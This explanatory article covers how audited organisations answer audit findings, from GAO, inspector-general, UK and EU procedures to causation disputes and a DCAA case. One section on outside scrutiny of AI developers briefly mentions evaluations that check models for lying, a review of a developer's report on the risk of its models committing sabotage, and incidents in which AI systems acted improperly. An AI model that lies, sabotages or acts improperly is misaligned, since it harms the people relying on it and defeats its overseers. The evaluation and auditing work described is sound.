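# How audited organisations respond to third-party audit findings and safety evaluations

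## What is an audit finding, and who gets to answer it?

In an audit, someone independent of an organisation compares what it did with what it should have done, and reports the result to people who need to know. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and parliaments rely on audits of public spending. Outside experts have recently begun to examine the companies that build the most capable AI models in a similar way. When an auditor reports a fault, the organisation usually gets to answer. It may accept the fault, correct a detail, or argue that the auditor mistook the cause, looked at the wrong thing or asked for more than the organisation can afford. Readers then have two accounts and, in most cases, cannot check either.

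*Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), published by INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, provides the reference definition for governments. It defines auditing as systematically and objectively gathering and weighing evidence to find out whether what an organisation reports or does conforms to established criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor; the responsible party, or auditee, which answers for the thing under examination or for acting on the auditor's advice; and the intended users for whom the auditor writes, such as a legislature, a board or the general public. The auditee is also really writing for these users when it sends its reply to the auditor.

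The phrase "third party" can be confusing because sources use it differently. In writing about AI, a third-party evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) excludes a company's own internal audit department, even one with some independence from the product teams. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses "third parties" in its glossary to mean the outsiders who receive an audit report.

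### Audits, evaluations, inspections and investigations

AI researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators putting a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analysing its responses. Some of these tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying. Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it. They use "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. In an audit, as they define it, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.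 An audit may draw on both evaluation and verification, so a model evaluation can provide evidence for an audit without being an audit itself.

In ordinary usage, an inspection is narrower than an audit. An inspector checks a site or product against fixed requirements on a given day. An incident investigation starts from something that has already gone wrong and traces its causes.

These labels are used loosely in practice. GAO counts anyone who does the work under its standards as an auditor, including people whose job title is "evaluator" or "inspector". OMB's *Revised Circular A-50* (2024), an instruction to federal agencies from the White House budget office, uses one definition of a response for audit, inspection and evaluation reports. The right of reply depends more on whether a report contains a finding than on what the report is called.

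### The four parts of a finding

A finding is an auditor's conclusion that practice departs from a stated standard. US government auditors build one from four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. The Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Writing Findings* explains the condition as the answer to "what happened?" and the criteria as the reason the condition is a problem.

For example, a hypothetical software company has a written policy that requires a safety test before every release. The auditor checks each of the past year's 12 releases for a test and finds that 4 had none.

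| Part | Plain question | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What should be? | Company policy requires a safety test before every release. |
| Condition | What is? | 4 of the year's 12 releases had no test. |
| Cause | Why do they differ? | The release software lets a manager publish without a test record, and managers of late projects did so. |
| Effect | What follows? | Customers received four products whose hazards nobody had measured. |
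| Recommendation | What should the company do? | Change the software so that it blocks any release without a test record. |

The recommendation is the action the auditor asks for in response to the finding. It is separate from the four elements, but it should follow from the cause. If the auditor had concluded that the company employed too few testers, the sensible recommendation would have been to hire more, and a block in the release software would only have left releases waiting. Arguments about cause get heated in large part because whoever decides the cause has mostly decided what the company must do and pay for.

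A finding does not always need every element. If the audit set out only to establish how many releases had a test, the condition is enough, according to the guidance on evidence and findings in GAO's *Requirements*. The definitions of the elements here follow the 2018 edition of the US standards. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, replaced that edition for performance audits (audits of how well a programme works) that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

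### Where each objection strikes

Suppose the company contests the finding. Its lawyers might argue that "every release" in the policy means every new product, and that three of the four untested releases were security patches. This is a scope dispute, and it attacks the criteria or the condition. If those three were the only patches among the twelve releases, the count falls from 4 of 12 to 1 of 9, which looks more like a lapse than a habit. The company could also object to the period or the offices the auditor chose, because GAO treats an audit's scope as its whole boundary, including the records, dates and locations. Auditors can partly protect themselves by settling definitions early. INTOSAI asks them to choose criteria that are relevant, complete and neutral, and to show those criteria to the report's users, who can then judge whether a patch is a release.

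A factual correction also disputes the condition, but accepts the auditor's standard. If the company finds a dated test log for one of the four releases in another department's files, the count becomes 3 of 12. How far the auditor should accept a correction depends on the evidence. A manager who only remembers that a test took place has an interest in the answer, and GAO rates such testimony below that of an unbiased person with direct knowledge. It also prefers original documents to copies, and direct observation by auditors to information they obtain indirectly. A log in the original file would carry more weight than the manager's recollection.

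GAO, the US government's auditor, limits "technical comments" to points of fact and editorial matters, as opposed to substantive issues such as methodology or findings. But factual corrections can also eliminate a finding, as they would if an auditor reported four logs missing and the organisation then located all four.

In a causation dispute, the audited organisation contests the cause or the effect stated in the finding. The company might grant that it skipped four tests but blame its outside testing laboratory, which a flood had closed for a month. GAO's guidance allows for this by listing factors beyond the control of the programme's managers among the common causes, along with badly designed policies and poor implementation. The European Court of Auditors likewise tells its staff that they may need to discuss a matter with the auditee's management to learn whether the auditee can fix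 the problem. If the company wins this argument, the four releases still went untested, but the recommendation changes from a block in the software to, say, a contract with a second laboratory.

The company may also dispute the effect by arguing that nobody got hurt. This objection is weaker because the US definition speaks of an "effect or potential effect", so the auditor can report that customers were exposed to an unmeasured hazard without waiting for an injury. But the auditor has to claim no more than that. If the draft said that the missing tests had made the products dangerous, the company would be right to object, because no evidence in the case supports that claim.

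In a dispute over resources, the company usually accepts the finding but objects to the recommendation. It agrees that it missed four tests and why, but says it can't block every untested release because it has two testers and each test takes three weeks. Sometimes this objection is also an admission that the company lacked the staff to carry out its own policy. In that case, the shortage may be the true cause, and the auditor should include it in the finding.

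### The possible replies, and why auditors ask for them

The auditee's official written answer is called a management response. In American usage, it takes one of three main forms: the auditee concurs, partially concurs or does not concur. Under the definition in OMB's circular, an agency that agrees with a recommendation must include planned corrective actions, where appropriate, and dates. If it disagrees, it must give reasons, including the legal basis where it relies on its reading of the law. Other institutions ask for much less, so an organisation that concurs may not be committing itself to a dated plan. The University of Mary Washington's *Management Response to Audit Report Guidance* tells managers to write two to five sentences in most cases, and to leave timelines and detailed plans for a separate document after the final report.

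Partial concurrence is the hardest reply to interpret, because only the text under the label shows what the organisation accepts. The invented company could accept the count and reject the software block, or accept the block and dispute the count. An organisation may send a factual correction with any of these replies or on its own. If it doesn't respond at all, US government auditors may still publish, provided they record that it did not comment.

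Auditors ask the audited organisation to comment on a draft report for three reasons. First, it is fair, because the report may damage the organisation and the people who run it, and they should be able to put their side to the same readers. Second, it makes the report more accurate, since the company knows where its test logs are and the auditor may not. Third, auditors want the organisation to act on the findings. If a manager signs a reply promising a software change by March, the auditor can check in April whether it was made, which auditors call follow-up. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* covers all three reasons, explaining that comments on a draft help auditors produce a fair, complete and objective report that includes the officials' perspectives and planned corrections.

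These purposes can conflict. An auditor who badly wants the software change has a motive to soften a sentence about the managers in return for the company's agreement, which would make the report less accurate. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI auditing. They would give companies set points at which to correct errors, add context and respond to preliminary conclusions, with controls to prevent undue influence. The company's objections would be documented and, where appropriate, included in the final audit record.

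### Outside scrutiny of AI developers

AI developers now face several sorts of outside examination, and each gives them something different to dispute.

Model tests are the most familiar. They mostly yield a condition, which is the share of tasks a model completed under particular settings. Unless someone has fixed the level at which a score becomes a fault, there are no criteria and strictly speaking no finding, so any argument will be about whether the test measured the right thing in the right way. Developers have plenty of grounds for that argument. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed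 with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and had narrowed its assessment, but received four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

In a review of a risk report, the developer first writes its own case about how dangerous its models are, and an outsider then checks the evidence and reasoning. The reviewer's report is therefore a reply to the developer, and any response from the developer is a second round. INTOSAI draws the corresponding distinction for governments, between engagements where the responsible party measures and presents the result and engagements where the auditor measures directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models in this way. Brundage and colleagues count that review among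 the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company.

In embedded assessment, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer. Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind in mid-September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access like that of employees. The contract terms strongly affect what they may publish. Embedded evaluators can see how decisions are made, so they have a better chance of establishing a cause than people who only query the finished model. Accenture's independence is open to question because, as NPR reported, it also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools.

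Incident investigations start with an event that everyone agrees was bad, and the dispute is about what caused it. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers hadn't expected.

Legislators can require a developer to undergo an audit, and they can also set the criteria. The developer then has less room to argue that the auditor used the wrong standard, though it can still dispute what the law means. Most current scrutiny is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". National audit offices examine public bodies under a legal mandate, but an evaluator invited by a company has to consider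 whether it will be invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Brundage and colleagues describe a more demanding practice, frontier AI auditing, in which a third party rigorously verifies frontier developers' claims about safety and security and evaluates their systems and practices against applicable standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both tasks. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The definition excludes tests run through the public version of a chatbot, because they lack the required access, and developers' internal reviews, because they aren't independent. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in this sense did not yet exist.

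They also point out that nobody has produced a generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for such audits. The invented software company was easy to catch because it had written down a rule and broken it. If it had promised only to take safety seriously, the auditor would have learned almost nothing by checking that promise. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and good industry practice as well as a company's own promises. Developers will find it easiest to object to those outside standards, because a company that never adopted a standard can always reply that the auditor should not apply it.

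## What reply must public-sector auditors seek, and what happens to it?

Public auditors have collected objections from government departments for decades, and they have settled rules about who signs the reply, how long the auditor waits for it and where it appears. These rules let readers see fairly well what the auditor and the department disputed in the finished draft. They do much less to show how the auditor arrived at that draft or to make anyone act afterwards.

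### What the US standards require of the auditor

The Yellow Book, GAO's auditing standards, covers GAO itself, the inspectors general inside federal agencies and many state and local auditors. It requires auditors to seek the responsible officials' views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, usually by sending them a draft, and to report those views.

If the officials answer in writing, the auditor includes their comments or a summary of them in the report. If they answer only in conversation, the auditor writes a summary, asks them to check it, and includes that. GAO prefers written comments but accepts spoken ones when a deadline is close, both sides already know the material well, or nobody expects a serious disagreement.

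When the comments conflict with the draft, the auditor must evaluate whether they are valid. An auditor who finds them valid and supported by enough appropriate evidence must change the report, and one who still disagrees must explain why in the report. If the invented software company insisted in a letter that all 12 releases had a test, the report would include that response alongside the auditor's reasons for not believing it.

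Auditors must explain to readers why they reject officials' comments, but the passage on officials' views doesn't require an explanation when auditors accept the comments. An auditor could therefore drop a finding after reading the comments, for good reasons or bad, and the published report would not mention it.

An audited organisation can't stop publication by staying silent. GAO's *Government Performance Management*, a 2026 report on how agencies review progress towards their own goals, recommended that OMB revise its guidance and that four agencies write down their procedures. The four agencies agreed and described what they would do. OMB provided no comments, and GAO published the report with a sentence noting this.

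### How GAO handles a reply

GAO also publishes a more detailed routine, its Agency Protocols, for the departments it audits. GAO normally sends a letter announcing the audit and expects the agency to arrange an opening meeting within 14 days of the request. At the meeting, GAO sets out its questions and the sites it plans to visit. An agency that thinks GAO plans to examine the wrong thing can object then, while the plan is still easy to change.

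After collecting and analysing its evidence, GAO holds an exit conference with the agency to confirm that the critical facts are current, correct and complete. GAO may bring a written statement of facts for the agency to check. The participants may also discuss preliminary conclusions and possible recommendations, but GAO doesn't provide those in writing.

GAO then generally allows 7 to 30 calendar days for comments on the draft report, depending on how soon Congress needs the report and how much the two sides have already discussed. The governing law, *Availability of draft reports* (section 718 of title 31 of the U.S. Code), sets the period at 30 days for certain audits of bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve Board. For other agencies, the head of GAO may allow more than 30 days only if the agency shows that it needs the extra time and that the report will probably be more accurate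 as a result. An agency cannot delay the report by missing the deadline.

GAO expects the agency to take a single position on how far it agrees with the draft and to explain any disagreement. GAO will consider further arguments, but the agency must send any supporting documents at the same time so that GAO can verify them. GAO then revises the draft where it thinks it should, reports whether the agency agreed, and responds to any disagreement. It typically reproduces the agency's letter in an appendix. It doesn't reproduce emailed comments but tells readers how it handled them, and it leaves out technical comments altogether.

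Section 718 also partly corrects the imbalance in the Yellow Book. When GAO makes a significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments on a draft, the final report must state the change and the reasons for it. The member or committee of Congress that requested the audit can also ask to receive the draft at the same time as the agency, so someone other than GAO and the agency can compare it with the final report.

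Agencies have more power over classified or sensitive material. GAO relies on the agency to review the draft and mark such material. If several agencies cannot agree on a classification, GAO applies the level chosen by the agency that the information came from. GAO keeps reports with classified or sensitive content off its website, so an agency's markings can greatly reduce the number of people who read a finding, although the agency cannot use the review to rewrite it.

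A staff guide from NOAA (2016), the US oceans and weather agency, describes how a comment letter was cleared before it reached GAO. When a GAO draft contained recommendations for NOAA, the responsible office wrote the reply, which then needed many clearances and the signature of the deputy secretary of Commerce, NOAA's parent department. NOAA and the department typically had 21 business days in all, nearly the whole of GAO's 30-day maximum. If a draft had no recommendations for NOAA, NOAA's audit staff could send factual comments straight to GAO. The letter GAO prints therefore gives the department's position, which may differ from the view of the manager who ran the programme.

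Federal law requires a second reply after publication. Within 180 days of the report's date, an agency that has received recommendations must send Congress and GAO a written statement of what it has done or plans to do. The appropriations committees get the statement with the agency's next request for money after that. This timing gives the statement some weight, because an agency that has not acted must explain why to the committees it is asking for funds.

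GAO follows up on the statement by asking for documents, checking that the agency is doing what it described and, where possible, checking whether the problem is going away. GAO keeps the recommendation in a public database until the agency has carried it out or met its intent in another way, or until circumstances have changed so much that the recommendation no longer matters.

### When an agency and its inspector general disagree

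Most large federal agencies also have an inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but reports to both its head and Congress. Circular A-50, which OMB reissued on 7 November 2024 to replace the 1982 version, sets out the procedure for disputes with inspectors general.

Each agency head appoints a senior official to oversee follow-up. Managers generally have 180 days from the final report to make a "management decision", which is their evaluation of the findings and final choice about what to do. The inspector general reviews their written response and reports any significant disagreement to the follow-up official, who settles it on the basis of the management decision.

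An official of the audited organisation therefore settles any disagreement with the auditor. Under the circular, managers may conclude that no corrective action is necessary, and the recommendation may then count as "resolved". There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice with managers, since they answer for running the agency and an inspector general who could order a change would later have to audit his or her own decision. But this leaves publicity as the auditor's main means of pressure. Inspectors general report twice a year to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress with comments. Within 60 days of that, copies become available to anyone who asks.

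The word "resolved" can also mislead, because OMB's circular counts a GAO recommendation as resolved once the agency responds in writing to Congress and GAO. This holds even if the agency writes on day 180 to say it will do nothing. GAO will still list that recommendation as open, because it closes a recommendation when something has happened. Officials can therefore truthfully tell Congress that the same recommendation is resolved or that it is still open.

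OMB can also require agencies to clear these statements with it before they go to Congress. This applies to statements that touch on budget policy across the executive branch, another agency's business or pending legislation, and to any others OMB asks to clear. OMB is itself a frequent subject of GAO's recommendations.

### California, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The California State Auditor's format makes disagreements unusually easy to follow. It prints the audited agency's letter in full, numbers the passages it disputes in the margin, and adds comments with matching numbers after the letter. If the invented software company had written that "every product was tested", the auditor would put a 1 beside the sentence and explain in comment 1 that the company could not produce records for four of them. GAO also answers disagreements in print, but the California auditor answers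 sentence by sentence, which makes it harder for either side to avoid an awkward point. The State Auditor then asks for progress updates at set times after publication and publishes its own assessment of whether the agency has done what it was asked.

In the United Kingdom, government departments mostly argue about an audit's facts first and about what action to take later. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, clears its draft reports with the department concerned so that both sides accept the facts before publication. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee can then question the department's most senior official about the report in public, and the official can't spend the hearing disputing facts already accepted. The committee publishes its own recommendations, and the government accepts or rejects each one in a document called a Treasury minute.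 One drawback is that readers of the audit report don't see what the department tried to change during clearance.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, calls its version the adversarial procedure. The Court sends its draft observations to the European Commission or whichever body it has audited, and the two sides discuss their disagreements. The Court decides the final text and publishes the audited body's replies with the report, normally without a rejoinder. When the Commission rejects a recommendation, readers therefore have to judge its reasons without the kind of help that California's numbered comments provide.

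All of these practices fit INTOSAI's international standard for performance audits, because the standard requires rather little. The auditor must give the audited body a chance to comment before publication, and must record in its working papers why it changed the report or rejected the comments. A national audit office can therefore comply in full without the public learning that there was a dispute.

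| System | Who replies | When | Is the reply published? | Who has the last word? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US auditing standards | Responsible officials | On the draft, within a reasonable period | Yes, in full or in summary | The auditor, who must explain any disagreement | Later audits revisit relevant findings |
| GAO | The agency, with a single position | 7 to 30 days on the draft, then a statement within 180 days of the report | Formal letters typically; emails and technical comments no | GAO on the report; the agency on action | GAO checks, and keeps a public database |
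| US inspectors general | Agency managers | On the draft, then a decision within 180 days of the final report | Comments on the draft yes, in full or in summary | The agency's follow-up official on action | The official confirms completion with the inspector general, as appropriate |
| California State Auditor | The audited agency | On the draft | Yes, in full, with numbered comments | The State Auditor on the report | Published progress updates |
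| United Kingdom | The department, then the government | On facts before publication; on recommendations after the committee reports | Clearance comments no; Treasury minute yes | The National Audit Office on its report; the government on action | Progress reports to Parliament |
| European Union | The Commission or other audited body | On the draft | Yes, with the report | The Court on its text, normally with no rejoinder to the reply | Later checks by the Court |
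| INTOSAI standard | The audited body | Before publication | National practice decides | The auditor, with reasons in the working papers | Expected, in a form each office chooses |

In every row the auditor controls the report and somebody else controls what happens next.

### A dispute from October 2026

GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published on 7 October 2026, shows most of this process. It is about a public website where the chief information officers of federal agencies rate the risk of their agencies' large computer projects. These ratings help determine which projects get closer attention.

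ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* (2026) reports that GAO made its own risk assessments of 53 projects, each with at least $35 million of development work, using the agencies' risk documents. GAO agreed with the agency on 27 projects, found less risk on 2, and found more on 24. Those 24 included Login.gov, a General Services Administration platform, and an Army personnel and pay system.

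GAO attributed the gaps to outdated ratings. Agencies had failed to update 21 of the 53 ratings on time under their own procedures, and two departments updated ratings less often than the quarterly schedule in OMB's guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 9 of the 21, which covered all of its projects in the sample. GAO said the potential effect was that a troubled project might not get the oversight it needs and might run over its budget or schedule.

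GAO made 17 recommendations to nine agencies. It asked all nine to ensure that ratings reflect a project's ability to meet its goals, six to update ratings on schedule, and two to move to quarterly updates. Five agencies agreed, and two of them, Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, gave dates. The Department of Homeland Security promised to improve the timing of its updates by 30 June 2027 but maintained that its ratings were already accurate. The Treasury took no position. The Department of Commerce and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) disagreed and pointed to their existing rating processes. GAO replied that its recommendations were still warranted.

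GAO seems to have the stronger argument, at least as ExecutiveGov reported the exchange. Commerce and War replied that they had a process, but GAO's finding was about the ratings it produced. An orderly process can still give a favorable rating to a project whose own documents list serious problems. To rebut the finding, the two departments would have had to show that their officers knew something about these projects that the risk documents did not contain, or that GAO had scored the documents badly.

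The agencies might have had some grounds to dispute the second point. GAO rated projects as riskier than the agencies did in 24 cases and as safer in only two, which could mean that agencies understate risk or that GAO's method tends to overstate it. The comparison can't show which, because both ratings are judgements made before the projects have finished. The projects' eventual costs and delivery dates would be better evidence.

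The agencies must next send Congress the written statement, due by early April 2027. For now, GAO's recommendations to Commerce and War remain open, and neither department has agreed to carry them out. OMB announced in April 2026 that it would close the dashboard and replace it with a more streamlined system, but it gave no timetable for the replacement and did not comment on GAO's report. If the ratings disappear along with the website, GAO could close its recommendations as no longer relevant without either department having carried them out.

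Replies to GAO are often less clear-cut than those from Commerce and War. In a report of 30 November 2026, GAO found no document that gave the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief finance official, the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policy. GAO asked for "unambiguous authority" to be assigned. According to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*, the department partially agreed with two recommendations about oversight and enforcement and rejected a third about succession planning for finance and anti-fraud staff. The partial agreement leaves it unclear whether the department will assign that authority in full, and GAO will have to establish this in follow-up.

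### How many recommendations agencies carry out

GAO's most useful figure is the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented five years later. In January 2026 it reported a rate of 77 per cent across the federal government. NASA's rate was 72 per cent, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026). In May GAO put the typical rate at over 75 per cent.

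A different GAO measure also comes to 77 per cent. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* counts the items that GAO has raised since 2011 in its annual reports on duplicated and overlapping federal programmes. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had addressed 1,662 of the 2,148 items (77 per cent), including 124 addressed only in part. They had fully addressed 72 per cent. This measure covers a narrower subject than the first, counts Congress's actions as well as those of agencies, and has no five-year limit.

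Either way, the rate is high for an auditor that can't give orders, though it's less impressive than it looks. GAO writes the recommendations, decides whether agencies have carried them out, and reports the resulting savings as its own achievements, so it has some reason to count generously and to recommend things agencies will accept. The rate also combines recommendations that agencies welcomed with those they fought, so it doesn't show how often agencies carry out recommendations they first rejected. Because GAO waits five years, the January 2026 figure reflects how agencies treated recommendations from around 2021.

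That delay matters because OMB has since revised its guidance on internal control, meaning the checks an organisation uses to prevent error and fraud. POGO's *OMB’s Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO*, an analysis by an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger oversight, quotes OMB's director writing that agencies had "overly deferred" to bodies such as GAO whose views do not bind the executive branch. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that since the March 2026 revision OMB has treated GAO's internal control standards as a non-binding reference. An agency that wants to contest a finding about its controls can now cite White House guidance when it argues that GAO used the wrong criteria. POGO counted nearly 5,300 open recommendations. GAO added 1,173 more in the 2026 financial year, and any effect of the new guidance on those will take years to show in the headline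 rate.

### Where the process breaks down

The first weak point is the exit conference, which takes place before the draft exists. Section 718 makes GAO disclose only significant changes that follow from comments on a draft. If GAO staff mention a possible recommendation at the exit conference and leave it out because the agency's officials object, GAO has nothing to disclose. The congressional requester who later gets the draft won't find the recommendation there either, and a reader of the final report can't tell whether GAO dropped a bad idea or a good one that would have embarrassed somebody. Other American auditors face even less exposure, since section 718 applies only to GAO, and in Britain the clearance of facts takes place almost entirely out of public view.

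It is hard to say how much auditors concede in these conversations, because the published report doesn't show which findings they agreed to drop or soften. Auditors could make this more visible by keeping a dated list of potential findings from the exit conference onwards and publishing what became of each. But officials would speak less freely if their first reactions might appear in print, and some of what they say at that stage keeps the auditor from making a plain mistake.

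Late comments on drafts are a smaller problem than they used to be, because both the Yellow Book and section 718 let the auditor publish on time without them. Delay in handing over documents earlier in the audit does more damage, because the auditor cannot make a finding without evidence.

GAO struggled to get answers during an audit that ran from March 2025 to September 2026. It wanted to know what access six teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had to their host agencies' computer systems. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* reports that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's requests for information on that access. The Department of Education and two financial regulators withheld some answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO could report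 that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but not how far the access went.

NOAA's chief lawyer went further and argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee from the minority party. The argument has only a slight legal basis. According to GAO's protocols, the law lets GAO evaluate programmes at the request of a committee, and a ranking member is only one member of a committee. But the same passage also lets the head of GAO start an evaluation on his or her own initiative, so it hardly matters who suggested the audit. GAO replied in the report that it had ample authority and had routinely obtained this kind of information before. GAO can enforce its access in court, but a lawsuit takes time, and the delay may be enough for an agency that only wants to avoid a finding this year.

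The last weak point is that what agencies write can differ from what they do. GAO sends agency heads a yearly letter about the recommendations it considers most urgent. NASA had three on its list in August 2025. By July 2026 it had implemented none of them, and the list had grown to four. NASA had 46 open recommendations altogether. GAO bases its count on what NASA did, regardless of what NASA wrote in its comments on the original drafts.

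A list of priority recommendations can also shrink when few of them have been implemented. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had 14 priority recommendations in May 2025 and 6 in June 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026), the office had implemented only one of the 14, while GAO had removed the priority label from eight others and added one new priority recommendation.

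Auditors can test what agencies do instead of relying on their promises. Between September 2025 and February 2026, GAO staff posed as members of the public and wrote to federal agencies to report faults that made websites or forms hard for disabled people to use. When GAO checked in May, 14 of 23 agencies had fixed the fault, while 19 had never replied, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026). GAO cautioned that the results did not necessarily represent how an agency handles all its complaints. The agencies could not negotiate over the test because they did not know GAO was running it. When GAO then made formal recommendations to two departments, Agriculture and Housing and Urban Development, they neither agreed nor disagreed.

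## How do audited organisations argue that a finding has the wrong cause?

An organisation can admit that it broke a rule but deny that the breach caused the damage. Managers usually make one of four arguments. They may say that something else caused the problem, such as a recession or a change in the law, or that someone else did, typically a contractor. They may say that the weakness was real but did no harm, or that the harm would have happened anyway. Any of these can be true, but managers who are at fault also have reason to say them, so the auditor has to test the argument against evidence.

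### An invented example

Imagine a benefits agency whose rules require a second official to check every claim before payment. An auditor finds that 20 of its offices have stopped doing the check. Those offices decided 90 per cent of claims correctly a year ago and now decide 70 per cent correctly. In the draft report, the auditor blames the missing check for the whole 20-point fall. The agency replies that the fall was instead caused by a complicated new claim form that every office had to adopt in January.

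The dates are the easiest evidence to check. If accuracy had already dropped by March and the offices only stopped checking in April, the missing check can't explain the early part of the drop. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them, though. If the form arrived in the same month that the checks stopped, the dates fit both explanations equally well.

The auditor then needs a comparison group of offices that received the same form, handled similar claims and kept checking. Suppose accuracy in those offices fell from 90 to 75 per cent. They never stopped checking, so the missing check can't have caused that 15-point fall. Accuracy fell by 20 points in the offices that did stop, so the missing check caused at most 5 points of their fall. The true figure could be lower if those offices had also lost experienced staff. The 5-point limit depends on the two groups being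 alike. If the offices without the check had easier claims, the form alone should have lowered their accuracy by less than 15 points, and the missing check would account for more than 5.

The agency is therefore right about most of the fall, and the auditor should rewrite the effect. A reduced finding still stands, because the rules required a check, 20 offices didn't do it, and up to 5 claims in every 100 went wrong as a result. The recommendation to restore the check also stands, although the agency can now fairly ask whether preventing those errors is worth the staff time. The auditor might also add a finding about the form.

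Now suppose the agency blames the contractor that wrote the software for the new form. The auditor would need to trace a sample of wrong decisions through the files to see whether the software produced the wrong figure or an official misread the right one. The auditor would also ask for the contract and the records of any tests before launch. If the agency accepted the software without testing it, the agency is partly responsible for the contractor's errors. This argument rarely clears the agency completely, because an agency still has to supervise the contractors it hires.

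An agency that says the missing check did no harm often points out that nobody complained. That is weak evidence, because people who receive too little money may not know it. The auditor can recheck a random sample of the claims that the second official did not check. If all of them are correct, the auditor should report that result and describe only the risk.

Testing the claim that the harm would have happened anyway requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the weakness. The comparison offices already provide one. The auditor could get another by giving experienced checkers 1,000 claims from the offices without the check, 300 of them wrong, without telling them which. If the checkers catch 50 of the 300, the check would have cut the error rate from 30 to 25 per cent, which matches the 5 points from the comparison. If they catch none, the agency has a good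 case that the errors would have got through even with the check.

### GAO and the Defense Contract Audit Agency

Real disputes are messier, partly because the evidence about cause often consists of what people said to each other. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks what contractors charge the Pentagon. It grades a contractor's internal systems as adequate, inadequate in part or inadequate, and a contractor with an adequate billing system may be allowed to submit invoices without review before payment. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008) covers 14 DCAA audits and a batch of price reviews at three California offices, which GAO investigated after complaints to its fraud hotline.

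In many of these audits, the final report left out findings that DCAA staff had drafted against a contractor. GAO and DCAA disagreed mainly about why. GAO blamed pressure from managers to finish on time and to report favourable opinions. In three of its 13 cases, it also blamed pressure from contractors or from the officials who wanted to sign contracts with them. DCAA answered that many of the original findings lacked the evidence that auditing standards require.

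GAO conducted more than 100 interviews over two years and checked the date and name stamps on audit files to see who had opened them and when. Its best-documented case is a 2002 audit of how one of the five largest defence contractors estimated its costs. Under a "letter of understanding", the contractor knew in advance which estimates the auditors would examine and could correct them before the auditors gave an opinion. At a meeting in September 2002, a manager at the contractor threatened to take an unfavourable report "to the highest level possible". The next month, the auditors still drafted an opinion that the contractor's estimating was inadequate in part, citing $11 million in unsupported labour charges.

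DCAA then promoted the audit's supervisor and moved him to other work in November, although he had asked to finish the audit first. In January the head of the office sent the senior auditor several e-mails demanding changes that would support an adequate opinion. A new supervisor issued that opinion on 10 February 2003. An Air Force official told GAO that he knew the office head had threatened the senior auditor with personnel action, and that he had advised the auditor not to lose his job over it.

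Missing paperwork does not explain this case well. GAO found that most of the working papers still supported the unfavourable opinion, and the Pentagon's inspector general had reached the same conclusion in January 2007. DCAA maintained that the evidence was insufficient and that it had made no advance agreement with the contractor. That position is hard to reconcile with the letter.

For the other audits, GAO relied more on patterns. In ten of them, DCAA reassigned the original auditor or supervisor, and the replacement dropped findings without adequate documentation. This is suggestive, but offices also move staff for ordinary reasons, and the evidence would be stronger with a figure for how often DCAA reassigned staff during audits that kept their findings. GAO did compare offices on when they issued reports. One office issued 92 per cent of its 2005 reports on contractors' internal controls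 in the last two weeks of the financial year, and 83 per cent in 2006, far more than most other DCAA offices. That supports the claim that targets drove the work, though it can't show why a supervisor dropped any particular finding.

DCAA's explanation was partly right. GAO agreed that a supervisor was right to remove two of the four findings in one audit. In another, an auditor had reported $3.5 million in possible overbilling without doing enough work to establish it, and DCAA later concluded that her procedure was flawed.

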